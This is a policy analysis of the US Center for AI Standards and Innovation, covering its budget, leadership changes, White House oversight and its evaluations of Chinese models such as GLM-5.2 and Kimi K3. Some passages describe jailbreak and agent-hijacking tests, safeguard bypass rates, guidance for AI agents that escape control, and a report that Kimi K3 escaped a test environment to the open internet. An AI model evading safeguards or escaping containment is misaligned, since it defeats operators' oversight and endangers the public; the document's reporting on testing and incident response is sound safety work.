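The case for parity is that a weak tester can miss what a model can do. A model's score depends on its setup, including its instructions, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. IFP points out that testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's highest ability. They also have to read long records of its work to see whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the question was flawed.

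A limited budget weakens some findings more than others. Suppose three testers spend two weeks trying to get a model to break into a simulated power company. If the model succeeds, the result is alarming however small the team was. If it fails, the model may be safe, or the testers may have given up too soon. A larger team with more computing time would make the second explanation less likely. A small office can therefore find evidence of danger more easily than it can provide the reassurance that companies and politicians often want from it.

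Parity would also help the government anticipate advances in AI. Companies keep secret much of what they know about their newest models, and IFP argues that few officials have the expertise to question the companies closely. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know which questions to ask.

The first argument against parity is that testing a model takes much less computing power than making one. The FAS memo cites an estimate that a secure cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced processors. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000. At 512 processors, the testing cluster would be about 3 percent of the size of Meta's and 0.25 percent of the size of xAI's. Those training clusters are now out of date, and testing also takes more computing power than it used to, since an agent that works for hours uses far more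 than a model answering a multiple-choice question. But a tester would still need only a small fraction of what a developer needs.

Overseers can also share the work with companies and other agencies. IFP assigns few people to general tests of ability because the companies already do those well. It expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help with tests involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where government scientists know things that AI companies do not.

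IFP is more optimistic about how long tests last. It expects that many can run for years before they need major updates, which would let the Center move its engineers to other work. That may be true of checks for political bias or hidden behavior, but it is doubtful for tests of hacking and science, which soon become too easy as models improve.

#### A comparison with car safety

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had roughly 800 employees at the start of 2025, before it lost a substantial share of them in that year's cuts. Even before the cuts, it had fewer than one employee for every 1,000 of the about one million people who work in American vehicle and parts factories. Nobody seriously proposes that NHTSA should be as large as the car industry.

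By that ratio the Center looks generously staffed, with at least one employee for every 310 at Anthropic. But most car workers assemble vehicles, which NHTSA's engineers do not have to inspect individually. Counting only the people who design new cars would be fairer, and would make both agencies look worse. In absolute terms, NHTSA at the start of 2025 was more than 20 times the size of the Center.

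NHTSA's legal powers also help it manage with a small staff. Manufacturers must certify that their cars meet federal standards, so they do most of the testing at their own expense. NHTSA checks a selection, investigates complaints and can order a recall. It buys cars for crash tests from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot withhold a model from testing or supply a specially prepared car.

The Center has no such powers, and it cannot buy a closed model without its safeguards. Its subject is also less stable, because new AI models acquire abilities that earlier tests did not cover, while the physics of a crash stays the same. Car safety is good evidence that an overseer can be much smaller than the industry it oversees, but weak evidence that a very small one can work without legal powers.

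#### A more useful standard

An office that tests for misuse has to match the people who might misuse the model, not Anthropic or OpenAI. To find out whether a model would help a criminal gang hack a hospital, the Center needs at least as much skill, time and computing as the gang would have. A few capable specialists could manage that. Matching a hostile government's hackers is much more expensive, and the Center would need help from the intelligence agencies to do it.

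This standard works less well for dangers that arise inside the companies. If the concern is that AI agents are taking over AI research faster than anyone can supervise them, the relevant systems are internal and run on an enormous amount of computing power. An outside tester could not reproduce those conditions with a budget of $10 million or $80 million and would have to observe them at the company, which makes access more important than money.

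### What the companies supply

The companies already give the Center its most valuable resource, early access to models with some safeguards removed. They can also provide computing credit, which is free use of their models up to a certain value. Both let a small office do much more than its budget alone would allow.

Britain is relying on help from AI companies for a new laboratory. The Treasury's October package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model credits. If the companies value the credits at list prices, providing them will cost less than £200 million. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the same announcement, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

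The laboratory will look for dangerous pathogens and has no role in judging the companies' models, so the conflict of interest is fairly mild. It would be more serious at a testing office. Suppose the Center needed $2 million of model use a year to test one company's products properly, and the company supplied it as free credits. If the company withdrew the credits after a critical report, the Center would have to find $2 million elsewhere, which is a fifth of its budget and about the cost of ten employees. Its managers would know this when they decided how to word the report, even if the company never made a threat.

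Access to models creates the same problem, and money cannot solve it. A company could end its agreement or provide a version of its model that differs from the one customers will get. The British institute has a larger budget but is in a similar position. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it needs to test.

Companies do have reasons to cooperate. A company that shut out the Center after a bad result would attract suspicion, especially if its competitors continued to take part. A favorable test by a respected government office can also reassure customers. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers for more money and support for the Center. That counts against the idea that companies simply want a weak overseer, although they would also be more comfortable with a better-funded office that runs voluntary tests than with a regulator that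 has legal powers.

Mowshowitz says Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. These testers could see internal systems that the Center never gets to examine. They would still use the company's computers and see only what the company lets them see, so their independence would depend on who pays them, who can remove them and whether they can publish without permission.

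The government could reduce its dependence by running models on its own hardware. Testers could then work without the company seeing their questions, which matters when a test draws on secret information about nuclear weapons. But the government would hold a copy of one of the world's most valuable models, and the FAS memo warns that foreign states would try to steal it. A company could reasonably refuse to hand over its model until the Center had a secure enough facility. Computing credit is the easiest of the companies' contributions for Congress to replace, since ordinary appropriations can pay for it.

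## What the Center has produced, and who directs it

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the Center published six evaluations of Chinese AI models. It also tests American models but has published much less about them. It has lost three directors since February 2025, and the White House has become more involved in running it.

### What one evaluation takes

The most detailed account of the work is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report that the Center wrote under its previous name. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and the Center finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July.

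The staff first downloaded GLM-5.2 and installed it on the Center's own cloud servers, using three kinds of advanced processor. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its own users. To check the setup, they repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results. The model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on those tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, so small differences in setup can matter a good deal.

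The staff then ran nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to measure what the model could do, before testing its security and safeguards. The last column of the table is inferred from the tasks, because NIST does not publish who worked on the evaluation.

| Subject | Test material | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 285 hacking puzzles | Offensive security |
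| Programming | 489 real software problems, and a private test in which the model rewrites tools in another programming language | Software engineering |
| Science and mathematics | Graduate-level science questions and competition problems | Mostly the ability to run existing tests |
| Hijacking of agents | 31 publicly known attacks hidden in emails, calendars and documents, plus attacks that an automated system develops for each model | Security of AI systems |
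| Safeguards | 30 malicious hacking requests, a set of sensitive biology questions, and 30 public "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards | Hacking and biology |

The Center uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine the capability scores. The method estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker, so the Center can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. On the Center's scale, a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher would solve about 91 percent of them (odds of 10 to 1).

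#### Computing and staff time

Tests of AI agents use the most computing. In July 2026 the Center and the British institute had Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One model could use a billion tokens on this test. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $5,000, which is affordable, but the total rises with every extra model and test.

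NIST gives no staff numbers for any evaluation. If six people worked full-time on GLM-5.2 for three weeks, their time cost about $70,000, at NIST's average of about $203,000 per employee. Under its 2027 request, NIST would spend about $11 million more on rapid testing and publish four more reports that year, or $2.75 million per extra report. The money would also pay for evaluations that the Center doesn't publish, so this is not a true price per report. But the size of the gap suggests that most of the cost comes from building the tests and keeping the equipment and specialists ready, rather than from running the tests.

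Building a good test can be slow. The Center began a partnership with the company Scale AI in February 2025, and their first benchmark came out 20 months later, on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale supplied much of the labor, while the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks.

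### Six evaluations of Chinese models

| Model | Released | Evaluation published | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Behind American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, and highly censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Well behind the leading American models at programming |
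| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The second covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI reported that the model solved 40 percent of the tasks in one hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, but slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test. CAISI also measured political censorship and found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking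 points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7 percent when they were in English.

CAISI (2026) posted its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. The result in the table comes from scores the Center published in July, alongside those for GLM-5.2.

#### Why private tests matter

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming ability. The Center disagreed, judging GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. These are some of the Center's scores, in percent.

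| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser software (public) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Rewriting software in another language (private) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Fixing real software problems (public) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Graduate-level science (public) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

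GLM-5.2 scores 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public software-fixing test and 36 points below it on the Center's private programming test. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, but part of the difference is probably because public questions can end up in training data, so the Center has to keep some of its tests secret. The mathematics test is no longer useful for comparing these models because they all score at least 95 percent.

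GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which the Center asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked it. In any case, someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

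#### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Center and the British institute published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, while Moonshot was still preparing to make the weights public. They worked quickly partly because their testing was less extensive. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of hacking tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

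Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated corporate network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without human help. A real company's network would be harder to attack, since nobody was defending the simulated one and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

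Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of the browser test, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on this benchmark, up from 21 percent in the Center's own report two weeks earlier. The change, which the two offices do not explain, suggests that gaps of a few points mean little.

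The Center's latest evaluation covers GLM-5.3. Researchers at Anthropic got around the same model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and has an interest in that result. But the Center had also found that safeguards did not stop GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from helping with attacks.

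### Tests of American models

In May 2026 the Center agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match instructions from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the AI Action Plan. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, so the Center has had agreements with five leading American developers.

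The reports on Chinese models contain the best public evidence of what these agreements provide. For its capability tests of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the Center used versions without outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The safeguards the companies had trained into the models stayed in place, so even these tests may have missed some of what the models could do.

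The Center publishes these American scores for comparison with Chinese models. NIST's list of the Center's posts includes a pre-deployment evaluation that the Center conducted with the British institute when it was called the AI Safety Institute, but no full evaluation of an American model under either of its later names. The list is incomplete, however, because it omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

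The unpublished tests may matter more than the published ones. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that by July 2026 the White House had made the Center one of its main ways of deciding which models are a major advance in hacking or other abilities. A confidential warning before release could also lead a company to fix a problem, whereas a report on an open-weight model usually comes out after the model is available to download.

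### Guidance on evaluation

The Center also advises others on how to test AI. NIST accepted comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance for testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. One companion publication covers statistics, and another covers monitoring AI systems after release.

The publication on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind, according to Executive Gov. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of exactly 80 percent on that benchmark. But the 100 questions are only a sample, so its accuracy on all such questions could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 percent. A company that advertises a three-point lead on such a test may therefore not have the more accurate model.

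In October 2026 the Center worked with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) to write ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that escape control. The practices are for organizations that train or test advanced agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists them, and they include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitoring systems, keeping evidence, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government.

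The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. An agent that breaks out of its test environment because an attacker told it to would not count. The definition also covers incidents that harm no one outside the organization, which companies might otherwise not disclose. Loss of control differs from the "demonstrable risks" in the Center's mission statement, such as chemical weapons, so the guidance suggests that the staff can still work on it when real incidents make it hard to ignore.

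The newest document is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. NIST published the draft on 24 November, and the Center invites comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift is a more direct measure of danger than a benchmark score, because a model can score well on chemistry questions without making a novice any more dangerous. It is also harder to measure, since testers usually have to compare people with and without the model.

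### Output compared with NIST's target

NIST's target for fiscal 2027 is four reports on frontier models, or eight with more money. The Center published five in fiscal 2026, one more than the lower target, and four of those came out in the last five months of the year.

However, the number of reports is a poor measure of the work. The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, while the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking and relies on two main tests. NIST would presumably count each as one report, so an office could meet a target of eight by publishing shorter ones.

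In fiscal 2027 so far, the Center has published guidance but no model evaluations. A pace of four evaluations a year means one every three months, so the Center was not yet behind in early December.

### The changes of director

Elizabeth Kelly, whom EA Crux Project names as the first director, led the office from February 2024 until she resigned in early February 2025, about two weeks after the change of administration. Officials chosen by one president's team commonly leave when the next president takes office, so her departure needs no special explanation.

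In April 2026, the AI researcher Collin Burns became the Center's director and lost the job four days later. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, raised this in a letter to Lutnick published on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Burns' former employer, Anthropic. However, Khanna is a political opponent describing what others believed, and he was still asking for the official justification. If the explanation is true, it adds to the Center's difficulty in hiring from AI companies, and a larger budget would not help.

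Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, then took over. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July 2026, after three months in the job.

Accounts of Fall's departure conflict. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall. The official's version is plausible, since the search for a successor apparently began before Fall left. But the department expected to announce a new director within weeks, and the Center still had no permanent leader in November.

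Raman has been the Center's acting director since July. A former dean of engineering at Purdue University, he had become head of NIST only three weeks earlier, on 30 June, and took on the Center while also running the rest of the agency. Khanna called the vacancy dangerous, pointing out that Kimi K3 had recently escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

### The order to stop publishing

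On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the Center because of growing national security concerns. A week earlier, Executive Order 14409 had directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

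Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the Center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let the Center publish as much as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the Center's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

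The administration has not published the instruction, so its exact scope is unclear. Complaints continued in August, when Khanna asked why the Center had been unable to publish assessment reports and why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies. On 8 November ABC News reported that the Center had stopped publishing its research.

Yet the Center kept publishing. These documents all appeared after the first report of the order.

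| Date in 2026 | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Model evaluation |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Model evaluation |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Model evaluation |
| 16 October | Practices for incidents with AI agents | Guidance |
| 28 October | DualChem, published by Scale AI | Benchmark |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance |

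The October date for the guidance comes from the NIST file that Hale links to. NIST also issued three related documents that are not on its list of the Center's posts, so they provide little evidence about whether the Center can publish. NIST issued a draft framework for evaluating AI systems on 7 August (NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026)). Its cybersecurity program produced the other two, a workshop report on 2 November (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)) and a draft classification of attacks on AI on 9 November, which NIST (2026) announced.

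#### How the reports and the documents fit together

The order may have covered only evaluations of American models. Every evaluation since June has been of a Chinese model, but that was also true in the nine months before June, so the pattern is weak evidence. The GLM-5.2 report also contains new scores for American models, which a strict ban on American results would have excluded.

Another possible explanation is that the White House dropped the order after Senator Budd complained. The GLM-5.2 report came out exactly three weeks after his letter. But a dropped order would not explain why Khanna was still writing about blocked reports in August.

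The best explanation is that the Center now needs permission for each evaluation and gets it only for some. CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Nine days would have left time to seek permission, but it is also an ordinary delay for a government report.

ABC News' statement was too broad even in November, because the Center had published guidance three weeks earlier. It is more accurate for evaluations, since the last one had come out 52 days before the statement. But the Center had also published no evaluations for 140 days between December 2025 and May 2026, well before anyone reported an order. By 5 December the current gap had reached 79 days, about as long as the gap between the evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

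#### The missing censorship results

Khanna also complained, more narrowly, that the Center no longer publishes results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, and the documents support this. The Center reported such results for DeepSeek in September 2025 and for Kimi K2 Thinking in December. The GLM-5.2 report covers most other subjects but has no section on them, and the assessment of Kimi K3 covers only hacking.

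This is odd, because the administration's own Action Plan directs the Center to study Chinese models for censorship and publish the results "as appropriate". National security is a weak reason for withholding them, since censorship scores would be of little use to hackers. The Center may have given priority to the risk of hacking, which had become more urgent. Khanna asked Lutnick to say by 1 September whether the Center would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

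Khanna's complaint about removed documents is harder to check. The announcement of the May agreements is missing from NIST's list of the Center's posts, though the emailed bulletin is still online. That is consistent with a removal but doesn't prove one, because the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking is also missing from the list, and NIST's page about it still exists.

### Direction by the White House

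The Center formally answers to NIST's director, but White House officials have been involved in running it since about April 2026, when Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. A senior Commerce official described the invitation in a report by The Information, which Reuters summarized on 12 October. The invitation came around the time of Burns' dismissal and before the order on publication.

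The same report described a plan to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The officials' names are not public. If the Center has 16 to 36 employees, three would be 8 to 19 percent of its staff and probably most of its leadership. It is unclear whether they have moved. ABC News' two sources, both former officials, described only an informal arrangement in November.

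In October, President Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating the government's work on AI. The Center's staff may now have to satisfy the commerce secretary, NIST's director, two White House officials and Clayton's office.

#### The argument that it threatens independence

Critics told ABC News that the White House could politicize the Center's findings, or have them altered or muted to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped the public would have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to set policy.

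A White House that wants American companies to win a race with China has reasons to dislike a report that embarrasses one of them. It might also welcome a bad result for a company it was quarreling with. The staff would notice this without an explicit order, particularly after a director had lost the job in four days. A Chinese company can also more easily dismiss a poor score as propaganda, even an accurate one, if it comes from an office that the president's advisers run.

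There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. The GLM-5.2 report, which the Center released after the White House became involved, includes findings that favor the Chinese model, such as its resistance to hijacking. The known interference concerns which results the Center may publish. Accurate reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models can still mislead if similar reports on American models stay secret.

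#### The argument that it brings coordination and influence

A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the Center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The need is real, because NIST has only an advisory role in the June order's testing framework, and a small office two levels down in the Commerce Department could easily learn of important decisions too late.

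Others told ABC News that closeness to Trump could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. Lutnick's invitation also suggests that the Commerce Department wanted the help, at least at first. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to break into a network could help criminals.

The case is strongest on coordination. The Center's budget has not changed since the White House stepped in, and the administration had already asked Congress for more by April. Coordination does not require control over publication, because the Center could share its results with the NSA first, remove dangerous details and then publish the rest, which is close to what Budd proposed. Greater influence would be worth some loss of independence from politics if officials acted on the Center's warnings, but nobody outside the government can currently see whether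 they do.

### What the interruptions did to output

If a change of leadership stopped the Center's work, the next evaluation should have been late.

| Event | Date | Next published evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly resigns | Early February 2025 | 30 September 2025, almost eight months later |
| Burns loses the job | April 2026 | 1 May 2026, within weeks |
| Press reports the order on publication | 9 June 2026 | 17 July 2026, 38 days later |
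| Fall's resignation becomes public | 20 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, three days later |
| Press reports the plan to move three officials | 12 October 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 |

Only Kelly's departure was followed by a long silence, and it was just one of several possible causes. Staff also expected to lose their jobs that spring, and the Center got a new name and purpose in June. Later leadership changes had no visible effect on evaluations already under way. The staff who run the tests evidently know their work well enough to continue without a permanent director, and they can reuse much of the test material from one model to the next.

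The lack of a permanent director probably harms work that needs someone with authority more than it harms other work. An acting director with a whole agency to run has less time to negotiate for earlier access to a model or to argue for the Center's budget. Candidates for senior posts may also want to know who they would work for. These effects would take months to appear, and the current hiring stop would hide some of them.

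The order on publication has obscured the Center's record more than anything else has. NIST does not publish how many American models the Center has tested or how many reports it has held back. If the Center warned a company about a dangerous ability and the company fixed the problem before release, the public record would look the same as if the Center had never tested the model.

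## Staff and expertise in the other civilian agencies

The Center can test whether a model could break into a power company's network, but another agency is responsible for protecting the network. Other offices control exports of AI chips, hold the government's knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons, or coordinate policy from the White House. Most of them lost a larger share of their staff in 2025 than the government as a whole did.

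| Agency | Part in frontier AI oversight | Staff before the cuts | Latest staff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protects civilian government networks and advises utilities, banks and hospitals | 3,395 | 2,285 | −33% |
| Homeland Security's weapons of mass destruction office | Chemical, biological and nuclear threats | 223 | 137 | −39% |
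| Homeland Security's science directorate | Research for the department | 537 | 402 | −25% |
| Department of Energy | Weapons science, mostly through its national laboratories | 17,607 | 12,431 | −29% |
| Department of the Treasury | Sharing of software flaws that AI finds | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26% |
| Department of Commerce | Export controls on AI chips, and the Center itself | 48,804 | 41,606 | −15% |

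The first three rows come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) and compare September 2024 with March 2026. The other rows come from GAO and compare December 2024 with January 2026. Neither source counts AI specialists. The department totals are also broad, since Treasury's includes the IRS and Commerce's includes the Census Bureau and the weather service.

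### CISA

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its budget fell from $2.87 billion in fiscal 2025 to $2.61 billion in 2026, and the administration has requested $2.49 billion for 2027, a cut of $118 million. Press reports of a proposed $707 million cut probably count the request's reductions without its additions. Even the 2027 request is more than 150 times the Center's budget, but most of the money pays for ordinary cybersecurity.

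CISA's headcount fell by 217 in the year to September 2025, and then by 893 in the next six months. The larger drop came later partly because deferred resignation kept many people on the payroll until the end of September. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also told Congress in March 2026 that more staff had left during a DHS shutdown, MeriTalk reported.

In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that DHS would hire about 600 people for CISA over roughly 12 months, once the Senate had confirmed a new director. This plan is compatible with the 2027 request to eliminate nearly 900 posts, although MeriTalk contrasts the two. Adding 600 people to the 2,285 CISA had in March gives 2,885, close to the 2,865 posts in the request, so the hiring would fill the posts left after the cuts rather than return the agency to its earlier size.

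By September, about 250 people had tentative job offers from CISA (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026) but were waiting for security clearances before they could start (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). If all of them started and nobody else left, CISA would still be a quarter smaller than in September 2024. Experienced people are still leaving. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the tracking of software flaws, announced her departure in October after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

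#### AI expertise at CISA

The most specific evidence about CISA's AI expertise concerns its chief AI officer post. Lisa Einstein became the first to hold it in August 2024. She had led a pilot program that tested how well AI tools find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). She left in 2025, and CISA had not replaced her by late May 2026, when models that excel at finding vulnerabilities were already in use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that other AI security experts were among the more than 1,000 people who left the agency, but does not give a number for them.

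The 2027 request would add 137 "critical positions" but cut $18 million from the fund CISA uses to raise cyber specialists' pay. It would also reduce penetration tests, in which CISA's staff try to break into an organization's systems to find weaknesses. Cybersecurity Dive reports a cut of about 60 percent, or 240 tests, which implies that CISA now does about 400 a year. If AI makes hacking cheaper, these tests would become more useful to small utilities that cannot afford their own.

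Congress has resisted some of the staff losses at CISA. In January 2026, lawmakers wrote in a statement accompanying a spending bill that CISA "shall maintain a workforce consistent with the personnel and FTE funded" (Nextgov/FCW 2026, *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels*). Two months later, CISA had about 1,000 fewer employees than the 3,294 FTEs in its 2025 budget. In September, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would require the agency to work out what workforce it needs (Starks 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). CISA began a yearlong review of its capabilities in October (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

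### Weapons expertise at Energy and Homeland Security

If a model gives a novice detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, a tester has to know whether the instructions are correct and whether they would get the novice past the step where amateurs usually fail. Much of that knowledge is classified, so the Center depends on the Department of Energy and DHS for it.

The Department of Energy lost 5,038 people in 2025 and hired 512. GAO's separate study of probationary employees gives a smaller overall loss for the department, perhaps because it covers a different period or group. Neither figure measures Energy's weapons expertise well, because contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories and GAO counts only federal employees. The cuts therefore mainly affected the officials who fund and supervise the laboratories, and losing them can delay a project even if no scientists leave.

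The Department of Energy's other AI work concerns the power supply and the security of computing. In the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its cybersecurity and emergency office lists the rapid construction of data centers and the evolution of AI among the changes it has to deal with. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the energy secretary and several defense and intelligence officials to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI.

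Homeland Security's expertise is shrinking and moving. Its weapons of mass destruction office had a budget of $409 million in 2025, but Congress broke it up in the department's 2026 spending law, sending some programs to the Federal Emergency Management Agency and others to headquarters. The administration had wanted to send the office's research to CISA. The Center may now have to look for its former contacts in several parts of the department, and some may have left.

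The 2027 request would cut the science directorate from 573 posts to 408. The administration requested $33 million less for the DHS AI Corps (a central team of AI specialists) and related staff than it had for 2026.

### Export controls and the White House offices

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell abroad. Its licensing officers have to judge how useful a chip would be for training AI and whether the buyer might pass it on. Enforcement agents have to trace chips through resellers in several countries. The bureau needs staff who understand semiconductors, shipping and company ownership, so an expert in testing AI models could help with only part of the work.

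IFP points out that policymakers need to know how far American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones to judge what the bureau's export controls should do, and the Center measures that gap. GAO does not report the bureau's staff separately from the rest of the Commerce Department, so the department's 15 percent decline does not show how many licensing officers or agents the bureau lost.

Two White House offices coordinate much of the government's AI work. Michael Kratsios heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross heads the Office of the National Cyber Director. GAO's count of major agencies excludes both. The offices advise the president and settle disputes between departments, but do not inspect networks or run laboratories. In April 2026, Axios reported that the administration had spent a year reducing CISA's capacity while giving the national cyber director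 more influence over policy. The director's small office would struggle to take over the work of thousands of technicians.

### How the Center borrows expertise

The Center reaches specialists elsewhere in government mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024. The founding members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Energy brought ten of its national laboratories, and Homeland Security brought CISA. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

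Members lend the taskforce their experts, equipment and other resources. Together they develop tests, assess risks and try to get models to do dangerous things. The Center therefore does not have to hire a specialist in every kind of weapon, but the arrangement does not create new specialists. A scientist who spends a month on a model evaluation is unavailable for other work that month, so an agency that has lost a third of its staff has less reason to lend one.

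The Economy Act also lets one agency order work from another at actual cost if the buyer has the money, the order is in the government's interest, and a private company could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. IFP suggests that other agencies could buy evaluations from the Center this way.

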